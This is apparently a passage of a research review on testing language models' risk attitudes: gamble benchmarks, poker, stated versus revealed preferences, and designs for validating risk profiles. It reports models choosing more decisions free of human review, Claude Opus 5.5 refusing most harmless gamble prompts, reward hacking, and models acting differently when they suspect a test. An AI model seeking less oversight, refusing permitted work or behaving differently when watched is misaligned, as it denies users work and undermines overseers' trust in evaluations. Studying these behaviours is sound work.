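To vary the stakes, the researchers used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The low payoff was half the expected value and the high payoff one and a half times as much, so the largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million. The table gives approximate risk premiums as a share of the expected value. (Mikaelson and colleagues give these premiums the opposite sign.)

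| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Sonnet 5 would therefore swap the largest gamble for a sure $7.6 million. It is reasonable for a person of ordinary means to become more cautious as the stakes grow. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of $100,000 would pay almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble, but would give up about 13% of the expected value to avoid the $10 million one. Rabin's proof about small stakes shows why a premium of 5% or 10% on a $10 gamble is harder to defend.

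Greater caution with larger sums makes small trials misleading, whether or not the caution is reasonable. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a modest sum, then gives it the whole portfolio and finds that it has become more cautious.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every level of the stakes test. But in another set of plain dollar gambles, Llama valued a 50% chance of $400 at only about $123, and Qwen always took the sure amount in the widest gambles, however small that amount was. One possible reason for the difference is that the prompt in the stakes test stated the gamble's expected value, so the models only had to compare two numbers. GLM-5.2, which has no reported result in the stakes test, valued the same 50% chance of $400 at about $65, but it was almost risk-neutral when it played for tokens on its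 own behalf.

### Whose tokens are they?

The researchers also told the models to choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents of the five models that distinguished between beneficiaries, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
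|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when they chose for a person. Since most people are risk-averse, the models may have correctly guessed that person's attitude rather than changed their own. An assistant meant to copy its user's risk attitude should make such guesses, so GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect consistency is a weakness in that role.

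Next, the researchers gave the tokens a purpose. More tokens would mean more processors for the AI, stronger steering of its later answers towards helpful behaviour, or $10 per token for the person. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain version, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. When steering was at stake, Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by about one token. GPT-5.6 Sol again didn't react. The researchers did not try to persuade the models that any of these consequences would happen, and real consequences might have a different effect from described ones.

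### Realistic scenarios

Thirteen scenarios put the same kind of gamble into a story. Six are about human affairs, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a treatment for a disease, and seven are about an AI's own situation, such as its computing power or user ratings. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of the scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen, meaning it gave up more than 20% of the expected value.

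That threshold suits some scenarios better than others. In the education scenario, average test scores will be either 58 or 82, and the expected value is 70. A model that always took the safe option would give up at most 12 points, or 17%, so no model could count as strongly risk-averse there. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also measured each premium relative to the spread of the gamble's outcomes, and compared it with the same model's answers when it saw only the numbers. By this measure, the story made Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted to only one, and Sonnet 5 to none.

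Opus 5 reacted most strongly to a scenario about its own autonomy. The AI can either make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble that sets the number at 80 or 10. In one answer, Opus 5 chose a fixed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45, and explained that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is true, "risk-averse" is the wrong description, because a risk premium measures caution only if the chooser wants more of what is on offer. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average number of unreviewed decisions and chose the option with the higher average. The benchmark scores that as risk-neutral, but a developer who wants a model to accept oversight might prefer Opus 5's answer.

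The benchmark summarizes the results in a risk profile with three parts: the model's average risk attitude, its sensitivity to the setting, and whether it switches to the sure amount abruptly or gradually as the offer rises. Every model, even Opus 5, scored zero on sensitivity to the setting, because that score counts only reversals between risk-averse and risk-seeking. A model can therefore score zero and still be more cautious in some settings than in others.

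### The pension fund

One scenario made even the most risk-neutral models cautious. The manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a certain annual return for the next ten years and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year over the same period. The benchmark takes the expected value to be 7%, the average of the two rates, which ignores compounding. Over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, an average of $2.16, and a certain fund would have to return 8% a year to match that. A model that accepts a certain 5.5% therefore gives up more than the benchmark records.

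Caution is easy to defend for a pension fund, because it owes fixed sums and a shortfall hurts its members more than a surplus helps them. Opus 5 made this argument in its cautious answers. But the same obligations can also justify taking the risk. In one answer, Gemini chose the riskier investment because it reasoned that a guaranteed 5% return would leave the fund unable to pay its pensions.

Two of Opus 5's answers to the same offer, a certain 5%, show how much can depend on the arithmetic. In one, it took the 5% because an investor with a relative risk aversion of about 5, a standard measure of how quickly extra money loses its value, would prefer it. That is correct. In the other it gambled, after calculating that even an investor with a relative risk aversion of 10 would value the gamble at 5.9% a year. With w as the final wealth from each dollar, that investor's utility is:

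u(w) = −1/w⁹

The scenario fixes one rate for the whole decade, so the gamble is worth only 2.8% a year to this investor, who should take the certain 5%. The figure of 5.9% would be right if the return were drawn again each year. Mikaelson and colleagues label this answer risk-neutral, but its argument for gambling rests partly on this mistake.

### When the model refuses to choose

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It always refused to choose tokens for itself when nothing else was at stake, and it refused 69% of the time when choosing for a person. In the scenarios, it refused 70% of requests about an AI's situation and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests with the same prompts.

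The researchers describe Opus 5.5 as showing "more extreme risk aversion", but a refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount. The refusals also seem to depend on the wording. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. It also refused up to a third of the requests for some gambles presented without a story. The refusals came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, so they are weak evidence of how the model weighs risks. They still matter to anyone who relies on the model. For example, a fund manager who gets no answer still has to invest the money.

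### One rule or a settled temperament?

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Across eight versions of the token game and the thirteen scenarios, the setting changed the older models' attitudes in 65 of 131 usable results, and the newer models' in 43 of 141. Most of the drop came from Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The setting affected between 5 and 13 results for each older model in these families, and at most one for each newer model. The trend did not hold for Llama and GLM, which became more sensitive to the size and spread of a plain gamble.

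The researchers suggest that the newer models look steady because they apply one rule, which is to take the option with the higher expected value. This rule gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, the older GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier by showing all the offers together or asking for reasoning first. Most older models could already calculate the expected value, but they more often chose against it because of the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

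The researchers tested whether models are less steady in scenarios where they depart from expected value, and found that this was only partly true. When the bad outcome was simply a lower number, such as less revenue, small changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15–24% of the range between the payoffs. When the bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closure, the change was only 1–6%, although the models were just as far from expected value. A rule such as "never risk the disaster" seems to produce steady answers too, so steadiness probably depends on the model having one clear rule, whether that is following expected value or something else.

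This explanation fits the evidence better than a stable risk attitude does, but it isn't complete. The stakes test stated the expected value, and four of the newer models still turned the gamble down more often as the amounts grew, so they can't have been following that rule alone. The evidence about the stories also comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not be what produced their choices. The difference matters most to users when the rule is hard to apply. A model that is risk-neutral only because it can calculate the expected value may behave differently when it has to estimate the odds. All seven leading models that Ge and colleagues tested did so to some degree when they were shown past payoffs.

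All of the benchmark's gambles also have even odds, so it doesn't test how models respond to a small chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that this case is especially important for safety.

### Risk-taking at the poker table

In poker, the odds aren't stated and no single calculation settles a choice. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players bet on two private cards and up to five shared ones. Two players must place bets, called blinds, before each hand. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before any shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

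When all six players at a table were copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 was the boldest, entering about 45% of hands and raising in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18–23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than each model's own variation over 30 sessions of 100 hands. They persisted when the six models played one another. Four models did not change significantly, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini, already the most cautious, became more cautious.

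At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini 8%. Rong and colleagues report how many chips the models gained in the hands they won but not how many they lost in the others, so we can't tell from these results whether bolder play gained chips overall.

The models also adapted to risk in different ways. The researchers raised the larger blind in stages from 10 chips to 200 while every player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points per stage. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. When the researchers cut only one player's chips, to 500 or 100, most models again became more cautious, and Gemini again hardly changed.

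Playing fewer hands may not be the safer response to higher blinds. With six players and blinds of 100 and 200, someone who always folds loses an average of 50 chips a hand, a twentieth of the starting amount. A model may also fold because it underrates its cards, which would look like risk aversion. The experiment is therefore good evidence of lasting playing styles, but weaker evidence of lasting attitudes to risk.

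A model's poker style is also a poor guide to how it will bet elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model at poker, went bankrupt in most of its *KellyBench* seasons, while GPT-5.4, the boldest, never did. Bad forecasts and faulty staking code may explain part of that reversal, but caution at poker still didn't predict which of the two would avoid bankruptcy.

### Do models act on the preferences they state?

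The comparisons so far have been between one set of choices and another. Many tests of preference are further from real work because they only ask a model what it would like. The experiments that check whether such answers predict behaviour mostly concern charities, lives saved or fairness, but they are relevant to whether a test of risk attitude can be trusted.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to compare 72 entities in pairs. The resulting rankings were consistent with the models' direct rankings of half the entities, with correlations of 0.91–0.92. In separate conversations, the models advised users on which of two entities to give money to. Their advice closely followed the rankings, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. The models also refused more often when a question involved entities they ranked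 low.

The rankings predicted the models' advice much better than the quality of their work. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about short passages and told the models that right answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. According to a later summary by Slama and colleagues, the differences in favour of preferred entities were under one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that the models carried out as agents. The strong result for advice is not very surprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question.

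A small effect could mean that models can't vary their effort, or that a preferred reward doesn't make them try harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) separated these explanations in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would bring about a stated outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

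| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better work when prompted to, but an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference. The experiment is limited because a ranking shows the order of preferences but not how much is at stake. In three of the four subject areas, even the low-ranked outcome saved lives, so equal effort for both may have been reasonable. The result for harmful outcomes shows that consequences can affect the work, at least when they are bad enough. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation.

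### From questionnaires to games

A preference can also lose its influence when it has to compete with others. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open models 15 economic choice tests about generosity, fairness and the environment. The models also played three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. In one, players contribute to a shared fund that returns more to the group than to the contributor. In another, they pay to avoid a possible collective loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. The researchers summarised each model's preferences with a formula:

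U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's money, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The researchers estimated these weights together with the model's tendency to make errors, plan only one step ahead or repeat itself, so that they would not mistake a slip for a preference.

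On the choice tests, the models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own (a was about one half). In the games, they gave it almost none (a was close to zero). Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models earned more for themselves than predicted from the tests even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

Choices in one game predicted choices in another much better. When the researchers gave the models characters with different priorities, a formula fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly pursued the priorities in its instructions. But the three games have similar formats. In each, the model chooses a number from 0 to 10 and knows its partner's strategy in advance, so it is unclear how well a formula would predict choices in a negotiation in ordinary language.

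This suggests measuring a model's risk attitude in decisions like those it will face, with the competing goals left in. Yamin and colleagues' work on diagnostic decisions supports this, since costs inferred from the models' decisions described the models better than the costs they reported. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also make models carry out the tasks they choose. Across 20 models, preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability increased. Preferences among tasks can therefore be quite coherent even when a promised reward doesn't improve the work.

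How a test asks for a choice also affects the apparent size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the heavy reliance on prompts that force a choice between two options, because the answers reflect more than genuine preferences. In Payne's mathematical gambles, for example, a forced choice made two indifferent models look cautious.

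### Answer, refuse or guess?

In much everyday work, the sure option is to say "I don't know". Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If its answer is right with probability p, answering is worth on average:

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, answering gains points on average only when the probability of being right is above 80%. At 70%, answering loses half a point on average. A random guess among four answers loses 2.75 points on average, but guessing loses nothing on a test without penalties. If the penalty is c points, the threshold is c/(c + 1), so it is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

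A model can answer below the 80% threshold, or decline above it, because of its beliefs, its preferences or its execution. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer and lose points even though it applies the rule correctly. If it is as loss-averse as the students Tversky and Kahneman studied (λ = 2.25), it treats the loss of 4 points as a loss of 9 and answers only above 90% (leaving aside any distortion of probabilities). It would then decline at 85% confidence, which is a mistake here because the goal is to maximize the score. Or it may correctly estimate a 60% chance of being right, work out that it should decline, and answer anyway. To tell these causes apart, a tester can ask for the model's confidence separately and check how often answers at each level of confidence are right.

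A good result on the Rethink Priorities benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on this task. The benchmark's main tests contain no losses, so they can't detect loss aversion. They also state the odds, so the model never has to judge how likely it is to be right. A model as risk-neutral as GPT-5.6 Sol could still answer far too often if it were overconfident.

Changing the penalty for wrong answers would also help to show whether a model calculates expected scores or applies a fixed level of caution. If it calculates expected scores, its confidence threshold for answering should rise from 50% to 80% to 90% as the penalty rises from 1 to 4 to 9, and it should decline more questions. With a fixed level of caution, it would decline much the same questions each time.

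## How can one test whether a risk profile predicts reliability?

A model that handles gambles sensibly may still be unreliable, failing too often in real work. To test whether a risk profile helps predict reliability, researchers need to measure its predictive validity, meaning how well its scores forecast later behaviour such as these failures. Economists have done this for tests of people's risk attitudes and found that they predicted behaviour outside the laboratory poorly.

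### The Dutch panel

*Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,122 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each person took one of five tests of risk attitude. The simplest asked how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10, and the most complex used 28 pairs of lotteries to estimate prospect-theory parameters. Everyone also made three financial choices in the experiment, about a portfolio, an insurance policy and a mortgage. Surveys recorded their savings, risky investments, investment property, financial insurance and self-employment, and whether they had chosen a higher deductible on their health insurance.

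The tests gave six scores in all, because the simplest one had a general and a financial version. Five scores predicted the portfolio choice and four predicted the mortgage choice, but only one predicted the insurance choice. The most complex test did worst. Outside the laboratory, no score was significantly related to any life outcome, even at the lenient 10% level. Chance alone should have produced three or four false positives among the 36 combinations of score and outcome.

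This doesn't prove there is no relationship. Only 4% of the panel were self-employed and 5% owned investment property, which leaves little variation to explain, and for five of the six outcomes the study had less than the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect. But the estimated effects were tiny. When Charness and colleagues pooled the tests that paid real money, a large difference in risk attitude (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of only about 4% of a standard deviation in savings.

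One possible reason is that people aren't told the odds in real life, so their choices depend on their estimates as well as their attitudes. Many also decide with their families or take advice. The tests predicted decisions better when the decision resembled the test, which suggests that a profile built from coin flips will mostly predict how a model handles other coin flips.

### Has anyone done this with models?

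Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model's risk profile predicts its failures in real work. Mikaelson and colleagues say there is no guarantee it will, and leave the question to future research. They mention reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, as one behaviour to try to predict.

The closest test compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that matter in language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times. The questionnaire's measurement consistency, meaning the steadiness of its own scores, was at least 0.93 out of 1. Contreras then collected the models' answers to ordinary requests and had 151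 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the trait closest to caution, it was −0.14, even though the raters' scores were most consistent for this trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Gambles may predict reliability better than questionnaires because they record choices instead of self-descriptions. But a choice about imaginary tokens is still partly a statement of what the model would do.

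Models' behaviour has some stable features that a risk profile might predict. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of 80 models working as agents. Of 318 features of the models' actions and language, 79 were steady within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished one model from another. The six traits the paper derived from these features were almost unrelated to the models' answers on a Big Five personality questionnaire. The paper describes the records as real-world, but they all come from public benchmarks.

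### A worked design

Suppose a bank wants a model to manage clients' savings. Before it collects any results, it has to define failure. For a client who needs the money in two years, failure could be a drawdown of more than 20%. If a client asked for growth, leaving everything in cash should also count as a failure. Otherwise, a model that never invests will get a perfect score. In *TrustTrade* (2026), a study of trading agents, Gemini-2.5-lite and Claude-Haiku-4.5 kept their drawdowns below 2.5% but earned less than 4%.

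*TrustTrade* describes those two models as strongly risk-averse based on these results. A validation study can't infer the profile this way, since a profile calculated from drawdowns would automatically predict the same drawdowns. The bank has to measure the profile first, in separate conversations, using gambles that resemble the job. These should include losses, small chances of a large loss, and repeated stakes from the same pot of money.

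The bank can check measurement consistency by splitting the gambles into two random halves and scoring each model on both. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the consistency of the whole test is approximately:

consistency = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.67 gives a consistency of 0.80. Zhao and colleagues used the same formula and dropped features that scored below 0.7. Consistency depends on how much the models differ from one another as well as on how steady each one is. On the Rethink Priorities benchmark, five of the nine models had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50 tokens when they chose for themselves, so the test can't rank those five, though each may be perfectly steady.

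Next, every model manages accounts in the same simulated markets, with new prices that it cannot have memorised. The models should all use the same tools and software, because these also affect the results. TradeArena, a trading benchmark described in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), might be a good starting point, since it records each model's trades, drawdowns and review of its own risks. The models should also state their forecasts, because without them the bank can't tell a reckless stake from a reasonable stake on a bad forecast.

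Finally, the bank has to check whether the profile adds anything to what it already knows about each model's ability. More capable models probably have fewer large drawdowns, and they also tend to choose closer to expected value. A profile could therefore correlate with failures only because both depend on ability. The partial correlation removes that shared part. If F is the failure rate, P is how far the profile departs from expected value, and A is ability:

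partial correlation of F and P = (r_FP − r_FA × r_PA) / √[(1 − r_FA²)(1 − r_PA²)]

Suppose the profile has a correlation of 0.5 with failures, and ability has a correlation of −0.7 with both the profile and failures. The partial correlation between the profile and failures, controlling for ability, is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. The profile then adds almost nothing to a prediction based on ability, and the bank could have used leaderboard scores instead of the gambles. For this comparison, ability should include forecasting accuracy as well as general benchmark scores.

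A relationship found in one set of markets may also disappear in another. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) compared teams' public rankings in a competition for AI agents with their rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track. They propose three increasingly difficult checks, which the bank could adapt by testing its predictions on new months in the same markets, then on a type of investment it had left out entirely, and then on familiar markets with renamed companies and irrelevant news.

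### How many models and how many runs?

Noise in either measure makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of profile × consistency of failure rate)

If the two measures have consistencies of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as about 0.38 (0.6 × √0.4). The failure rate is usually the noisier measure. Suppose models fail in 10% of runs on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 30 runs per model, chance adds a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the consistency of the failure rate is only 0.35. It rises to 0.5 with about 56 runs and to 0.84 with 300. Recording the size of each drawdown, not only whether it passed 20%, gives more information from the same runs.

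More runs don't make up for having too few models. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.05 to 0.72. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38, a study needs about 50 models. *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian tendencies, tested 14 models. Answers to its open-ended questions had a correlation of 0.65 with behaviour in realistic situations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91. For multiple-choice questions the correlation was 0.01, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.61, which doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

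Models from one family make the problem worse, because they share training data and methods. A common approximation for the number of independent models is:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ab]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and a and b measure how similar models in the same family are in their risk profiles and failure rates, respectively. Twenty models in five families of four, with a and b both 0.8, provide about as much information as seven independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.4 then runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Contreras addressed this by choosing models from 17 developers and repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn, which changed none of the conclusions.

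Ruin is rare, so its rate needs a separate calculation. If a model's true chance of ruin is 1% per run, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent runs without ruin. A record of 300 runs without ruin is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, which is high for a bank with 100,000 clients. If the 300 runs were ten repeats in each of 30 markets and the repeats all turned out alike, the bank would have only 30 independent cases, and the true rate could be almost 10%.

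Finally, the leading models may differ too little in risk attitude for any study to find a relationship. If a correlation is 0.6 among models in general, it falls to about 0.18 in a group whose profiles vary only a quarter as much (assuming the link stays the same). A weak result would then mean that the profile doesn't help to choose among these models, not that risk attitude has no effect on drawdowns.

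The bank could get around this by training copies of a single model to be more cautious or bolder and seeing whether their drawdowns differ. This would also be better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different companies' models. The bank would need to check the copies' general ability, because training for caution can damage other skills, as it seems to have done to Mistral-7B.

### Medicine and defence

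The same design works in other fields with different failures and tasks.

| | Finance | Medicine | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Drawdown above 20% | Missed emergency | Unwarranted escalation |
| Opposite failure | Cash left idle | Unnecessary referral | No response to a real attack |
| Profile | Gambles with losses and repeated stakes | Weight given to missed cases and false alarms | Chance of war accepted when the odds are stated |
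| Realistic task | Simulated accounts | Patients with known outcomes | Simulated crises |
| Ability | Forecasting accuracy | How well the model's probabilities rank patients | Accuracy in predicting the opponent |

In medicine, the profile can come from decisions about patients instead of gambles for money. Yamin and colleagues, in their work on diagnosis, assume that a model usually takes the action with the lowest expected cost but sometimes departs from it:

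P(action) = e^(−expected cost of the action) / (sum of the same term over all actions)

For example, the expected loss from sending a patient home is the model's own probability of disease times the loss it assigns to a missed case. The fitting program looks for the losses that make the model's actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between losses can be interpreted, because large losses with a lot of random error predict the same decisions as small losses with little error. A hospital could estimate these ratios from the model's decisions about one group of patients and use them to predict missed emergencies in another group. Testing on the same patients would only show how well the ratios fit the decisions used to estimate them.

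Emergencies may also be scarce in the data. If 1% of patients have one, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100. A model that misses five of them has an observed miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. To narrow that range, the hospital can include every known emergency from several years along with a sample of other patients. It then needs to correct for the changed proportions when it calculates how many referrals are unnecessary.

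This is much harder to test in defence because there are no real outcomes to use. In a simulation, the designers can set the chance that each action leads to war and work out which escalations were bad bets. Alternatively, experts can judge the transcripts without knowing which model produced them, and researchers can report how often the experts agree. Either method can show that a profile measured with gambles predicts behaviour in a simulation, but neither can establish that it predicts behaviour in a real crisis.

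### Familiar questions, wording and updates

A model may have seen the test questions in its training text. A textbook chapter, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), warns that leaked experimental materials can let a model do well from memory alone. In a risk test, memory can instead make a model's choices look human, as may have happened with the St. Petersburg game. Changing the payoffs helps, but testers should also change the problem's structure, as Huang and colleagues did when they limited the number of tosses.

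Wording can change how models rank as well as their scores. Contreras asked about the same habits with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the resulting rankings were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). If a study uses only one format, whether the profile appears to predict failures might depend on that format. The study should measure the profile in several formats and report the result for each.

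A profile also describes only one version of a model, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals showed. The bank should record the exact version it tested and repeat a short set of gambles after every update. If the scores change more than they usually vary between repeats, the bank needs to rerun the realistic tasks before relying on the old result.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which leading models sorted transcripts of tests and real conversations better than chance, though the best still did worse than people. This ability can bias results in either direction, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures it. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or behave badly because a simulation has no real consequences, so that if it knows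 the money is imaginary, it has little reason to avoid a drawdown.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when its reasoning mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing such mentions changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

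Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't provides weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This difference may arise because the most obvious hazards both look like tests and are easier to avoid. In one run, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction. The researchers conclude that recognising a test doesn't seem to influence the outcomes systematically. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some runs may be in the wrong group.

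The worst case for a validation study is a model that recognises both the gambles and the realistic task as tests. If some models become cautious whenever they suspect a test, their scores on the two will agree, and the profile will appear to predict failures. That agreement could vanish once the models handle real money. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

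The best way to keep a model from recognising a test is to use real cases. A hospital can have a model read patients' records as they arrive and give advice that the staff don't see, then compare that advice with what happened to the patients. The records are the same ones the model would see in real use, so they contain far fewer signs of a test. A bank can do the same with clients' portfolios by recording the trades a model recommends without making them.

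### Predicting one model across situations

Comparing models helps a bank decide which one to buy. Once it has bought one, it needs to know in which situations that model is likely to fail, and it can't learn that from a ranking of models. Slama and colleagues studied preferences within individual models, comparing each model's behaviour with its own preference ranking.

For risk, the bank could write 200 client situations that differ in the stakes, the deadline and the client's recent losses. In each situation, it would measure the model's certainty equivalent in a matching gamble, then record the drawdowns when the model manages that client's account. With 200 independent situations, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.51, much narrower than with 20 models. Testing a single model also holds general ability constant, but the situations still vary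 in difficulty. The bank should control for that, perhaps by using other models' average failure rate in each situation.

A correlation can be strong even when the differences in accuracy are too small to matter in practice. Slama and colleagues, for example, found correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy in two of the models, but the differences in accuracy were tiny. The bank should therefore also report how much the failure rate rises between the situations with the lowest and highest scores.

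The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results. Models that generally take large positions may suffer more drawdowns than cautious ones, but a single good model takes its largest positions when the odds are best, so those may be among its safest trades. If the bank used the comparison between models to decide when to overrule the one it had bought, it would intervene at the wrong times.
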